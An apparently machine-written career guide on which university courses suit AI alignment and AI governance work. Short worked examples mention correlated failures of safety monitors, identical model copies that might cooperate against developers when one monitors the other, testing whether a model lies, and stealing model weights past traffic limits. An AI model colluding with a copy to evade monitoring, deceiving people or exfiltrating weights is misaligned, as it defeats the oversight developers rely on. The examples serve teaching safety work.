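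Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. They shared it through colleagues, department mailing lists and group chats, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. It also asked about academic careers, and a mathematics degree could become less useful for those but stay useful for alignment. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety. If many others make that move, new graduates will face more competition for what may be a small number of theory jobs.

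The argument against a mathematics degree is that if AI can prove theorems, alignment will need fewer people who can. Etingof and Gerovitch reply that people will still have to formulate questions and decide which ones matter, and they name AI safety as a promising source of jobs for mathematicians. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, though they admit that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too.

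Here is a case where the choice of question matters more than the proof. Suppose a company runs three monitors on an AI model, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If the monitors make their mistakes independently, the share of harmful actions that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three. An AI could immediately give a correct proof of this. But if the monitors rely on the same model and miss the same actions, 10% get through, which is 100 times as many. Mathematics students get a lot of practice in asking what a theorem assumes, but finding out that the monitors share a model is more of an engineering question.

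Checking long proofs takes mathematical skill as well. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after its October release because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Proof-checking software can catch such errors in proofs written in a formal language, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement captures the safety property the researchers care about.

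AI progress doesn't clearly favour either major, because it makes both code and proofs easier to produce. For now, people who understand code or proofs well can catch mistakes that others would miss. Students who expect AI to become better than them at catching mistakes too before they graduate have little reason to choose a subject for its skills alone. They might do better to choose the path that sounds most interesting, which is what a third person who replied to the school-leaver asked about.

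### Two sample plans

These plans are for a four-year degree and a student who leans towards empirical research. They leave out courses that the major normally requires.

| Year | A mathematics major adds | A computer science major adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introductory programming in Python | Linear algebra; a second calculus course |
| 2 | Data structures and algorithms; statistics | Probability; statistics |
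| 3 | Machine learning, then deep learning | Machine learning, then deep learning |
| 4 | A project course that involves a lot of code | A project course, or proof-based linear algebra for a future theorist |

Many computer science degrees already require linear algebra and some calculus, which leaves room for one or two other courses. Students should read the syllabus of any course called "artificial intelligence" before counting it as machine learning, because many of these courses mainly cover older methods that don't learn from data. A mathematics major should check that the degree requires probability and, if it doesn't, take it before statistics. Mathematics majors who plan to do theoretical work could take complexity theory in the fourth year instead of the project course.

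The interviewer who spoke to the eleven researchers advised newcomers to finish each project with something others can see, such as a clear write-up or working code. This is especially useful for mathematics majors, whose grades give an employer little evidence that they can program.

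## Courses for governance work, and the place of philosophy

Students who plan to work in AI governance usually need fewer of the core courses, though the number depends on the job. Policy staff in government turn proposals into laws and rules. Governance researchers work out which proposals would help. Technical governance specialists find out whether a rule can work in practice, for example whether an inspector could tell what a company is using its chips for. Most of the advice comes from people who know Washington, so it may apply less well in other countries.

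### Policy work in government

The most detailed course advice is in *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, which draws on its writers' years of policy work in Washington and anonymous advice from about 20 other professionals. It suggests public policy, government, international relations, law, economics and history, plus statistics for students who want to analyse data at a think tank. Policy jobs don't usually require a particular major, but the guide advises science students to add a few policy classes and social science students to add some technology classes.

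Courses on law and political institutions teach students how a policy idea becomes an enforceable rule. Suppose Congress passes a law that requires companies to test "advanced" AI models and leaves an agency to define "advanced". The agency can use only the powers Congress has given it. If the law doesn't let it demand the test results, a good definition won't help much. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that getting such details right is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with good ideas.

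According to *Degrees for a Policy Career*, from America's Future, employers slightly prefer economics to other undergraduate degrees and value statistics courses even more. They learn less about an applicant from a political science degree, because many students choose it when they have no better idea of what to study.

Writing matters in almost every policy job. Officials read memos, short documents that explain a problem and recommend a decision, and academic essays are poor practice for writing them. A class that assigns memos also gives students the writing sample needed for many internship applications. A public speaking class is useful too. Parsons (2026), in *A Career in Technology Policy*, counts classes on spoken presentations among the best in graduate school because they taught students to lengthen or shorten a summary at very short notice.

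Leike's advice to choose harder classes is riskier here. The undergraduate guide recommends keeping a grade average above 3.5 and considering easier classes. Suppose a student would average 3.55 over 32 courses, but takes four very hard ones and gets 3.0 in each instead of 3.7. The average falls by:

4 × 0.7 / 32 ≈ 0.09

The drop is small, but it takes the student below 3.5. Future economists are an exception, because some PhD programmes look for a high grade in real analysis.

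### Governance research

In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo mainly advises governance researchers to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it. He lists about two dozen topics and says that, as far as he thought, no one was a world expert on applying any of them to advanced AI. He thinks a newcomer could plausibly write something that advances one of them within six months, and can move on to broader strategy later. The list dates from 2023, so students should check which topics still lack an expert.

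Students should choose courses to suit the governance topic they want to work on. A student interested in gaps in US controls on chip exports to China needs international relations, trade law and perhaps Chinese. One who wants to know how the government could audit technology companies needs administrative law and accounting. A thesis is a good way to start on either topic, because a supervisor will comment on the work.

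Ngo also thinks people overrate analysis and underrate concrete proposals. He doubts that quantitative models of big questions are worth much, because even a very successful model might only triple his confidence in a claim, from 25% to 75%, while one plan could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another.

That is a reason not to spend a whole degree on modelling, but statistics is still worth taking. Researchers need it to check the studies behind a proposal, and some employers expect data skills. The undergraduate guide gives the example of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that often requires technical skills or at least technical literacy.

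### Technical governance

Technical governance work requires the core courses plus some knowledge of hardware or security. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with the limits on chip exports that the United States introduced in October 2022. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to avoid the limits.

A computer architecture course helps a student see such a gap in advance. Suppose a rule bans only chips that are fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. A manufacturer keeps the calculating speed and cuts the data speed by a third, so each exchange takes 1.5 times as long. If training a model normally takes 80% of its time for calculation and 20% for exchanging data, the new training time is:

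0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1

Training takes only 10% longer, and the manufacturer can export the chip legally.

Security courses matter because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A thief could copy 1 terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries 1 gigabyte a second. If the data centre capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes a second, the theft would take about 28 hours, giving staff more time to notice. A security student would also ask whether the thief could compress the file, split it across several connections or walk out with a disk.

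People who test models for dangerous abilities need programming, statistics and machine learning, much as empirical alignment researchers do. Advisers to officials need less depth in these subjects, but they have to follow a research paper and explain to a senator's staff what its tests can't show.

### Whether a technical degree is the better start

One view is that a technical degree is more valuable for governance work because fewer people in the field have one. 80,000 Hours says governance and policy organisations badly lack people with quantitative backgrounds, and that even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington. Ngo likewise says that any degree related to computer science or AI helps in policy jobs. Students can also learn about government after a technical degree, whereas few political science graduates go back to learn linear algebra.

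The opposing view is that success depends on political skill, writing and knowledge of institutions. Politicians have no time to become experts, so they rely on people they trust. 80,000 Hours says relationship-building matters as much as expertise in US government jobs, and that staff need to know only enough about AI to discuss it seriously. Even engineers who move into policy should expect reading and writing to define their careers, according to TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025).

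These views conflict less than they seem to, and 80,000 Hours holds a version of both. Political skill may well decide who succeeds, but a politics degree isn't the main way to get it. People learn much of how government works on the job and build relationships by meeting people, so the second view supports a summer internship in Washington more than a particular major. 80,000 Hours also says that a job showing real knowledge of AI is often worth more than a generic policy background.

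Fellowships, which place people in government or think tanks for months or years, offer partial evidence of what preparation governance work requires. Many require a master's degree or doctorate. The undergraduate guide lists some that accept recent graduates, including a 6-to-12-month think tank placement in AI or biosecurity policy and a two-year research post at Princeton. TechCongress runs a ten-month junior fellowship in Congress that occasionally takes recent graduates, though most of its junior fellows have worked for several years. The guide describes these programmes by career stage and doesn't mention a required major for any of them. Its list may be out of date, so applicants should check the current rules.

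The first degree also matters less for students who go on to graduate school. Think tanks and the executive branch care more about graduate degrees than congressional offices do, as 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* explains. A computer science student can take a policy master's after a year or more of work. Going the other way is harder because students usually need mathematics and programming from the start of a technical master's.

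Students who would do equally well in either subject should therefore lean towards the technical degree and add three or four policy courses. Those who dislike mathematics shouldn't force themselves through it, since many policy jobs need only programming, statistics and an introduction to machine learning, and some need less. Most US federal jobs are closed to non-citizens, so they have more reason to build technical skills that think tanks and independent auditors can use.

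### New degrees that combine AI and policy

Some universities now combine the two subjects, but they require very different amounts of technical work.

Syracuse University's AI Policy Minor has 18 credits. Half go to three required courses on policy analysis, AI and society, and AI policy. The rest go to one technical course and two electives. The technical course can be geographic information systems (the analysis of maps and location data), so a student can finish without a programming course. A student who wants more technical training could use both electives for data science, making half of the minor technical.

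The University at Buffalo offers a full major in *AI and Policy Analysis*. Students start with AI ethics and the social effects of technology, take "a few technology classes" for basic statistics and computing, and go on to democracy and comparative politics. Another university page for the major instead lists how machine learning works, formal logic and the theory of knowledge, which would better fit the university's degree in AI and logic. Applicants should therefore ask for the current requirements.

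The University of Birmingham's Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy BSc had the clearest technical requirements, but the university is no longer recruiting students to it. Its compulsory modules included mathematics, an introduction to AI and computational thinking, and machine learning with real public-sector data. These made up 60 credits, a sixth of a standard 360-credit English degree. Students who choose their own mix of courses can still use it as a model.

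| Programme | Programming | Statistics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syracuse minor | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Buffalo major | Basic computing | Basic | Unclear |
| Birmingham degree (closed to applicants) | Introductory | Within data science and research modules | One compulsory module |

None of the three requires enough technical work for a career in testing models. The Syracuse minor mostly covers policy, so a computer science major who adds it would be better prepared for that career than a politics major who does.

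Nobody knows yet how employers will treat these degrees. Buffalo had 30 students across all its new AI degrees in early 2026 and had admitted nearly 200 more for the autumn (University at Buffalo, 2026). The *AI Policy Undergraduate Minor* page from Syracuse's Maxwell School advertises 56% higher wages for workers with AI skills. That figure is for workers in general, many of whom probably have far more technical training than the minor requires.

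### What philosophy courses add

Leike's 2016 syllabus put philosophy among the main subjects for alignment because philosophy supplied some of the tools for thinking about superintelligent agents. The undergraduate policy guide doesn't list philosophy among its suggested subjects, though the list isn't meant to be complete. Which philosophy courses help depends on the type of work.

Ethics is most useful for deciding how a model should behave when people disagree. Suppose three users rank a model's three possible answers. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Developers can't simply train the model to give the answer the majority wants, because whichever they choose, two of the users would prefer another. Courses in political philosophy and economics also cover this problem.

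Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain, matters most in theoretical research. Suppose two identical copies of a model must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, therefore recommends defecting. But identical copies given the same input may always choose alike, and then the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 each. Evidential decision theory, which also counts what a choice reveals about the other copy, therefore recommends cooperating. The difference matters for safety if developers use one copy of a model to monitor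 another, because the two copies might cooperate against the developers.

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and evidence, helps with testing for deception. A model that states something false may be lying or mistaken. To tell which, a researcher could ask the same question in a setting where the model has no reason to mislead and see whether the answer changes. Philosophy of mind covers what it would take for a model to have beliefs or be conscious. Syracuse includes AI consciousness and rights among the questions for its policy students.

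### The objection to purely conceptual research

Ngo warns that many junior researchers want to do "conceptual research". He advises them to assume it's useless until it leads to code or theorems, and to expect to write the code or prove the theorems themselves. He makes an exception for threat modelling (working out how AI could cause a catastrophe), but finds most of that too vague to be useful as well.

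His reason is partly that a bug or a failed proof shows a researcher that an idea was wrong, while a vague argument can go unrefuted for years. Senior researchers can sometimes work at a higher level because they already have intuitions from hands-on work.

But Ngo also thinks that asking the right question often matters more than a concrete result. He says a large part of inventing game theory was thinking to ask what the best strategy is in a precisely defined two-player game. So he objects to stopping at the concept. The distinction between lying and being wrong, for example, becomes useful once someone builds a test around it.

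A philosophy major who wants to do alignment research should therefore add either programming, statistics and machine learning, or enough mathematics to write proofs. Since Ngo wrote his advice, coding agents have made it possible for a philosopher to run a simple experiment with much less programming practice, but the philosopher still has to check that the experiment measures what the argument is about. In governance, the equivalent of code or a theorem is a proposal specific enough for an official to adopt or reject.

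### Social science and experiments with people

Some alignment methods depend on human judgment. In debate, which Ngo recommends studying, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. Debate is meant to help people supervise models that know more than they do. Whether it works with human judges depends on how easily a confident but wrong argument misleads them.

Computer science students rarely learn to run such experiments. Suppose 20 people each judge 10 debates with two possible answers, and 60% of the 200 verdicts are correct. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 53% to 67%, so the judges would seem to do better than guessing.

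But some people are better judges than others, so verdicts from the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the number of independent verdicts that the data are worth is:

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 71

The interval widens to about 49% to 71%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Having 200 people judge one debate each would avoid this problem, though recruiting them would cost more.

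A course in experimental psychology or survey methods teaches students to plan for this before they collect data. It also covers how to recruit participants, word questions without hinting at the answer, and get consent and ethical approval. One such course is enough for most empirical researchers. A psychology major who wants to run these experiments full-time should add programming and machine learning, so they can set up the models that people judge.
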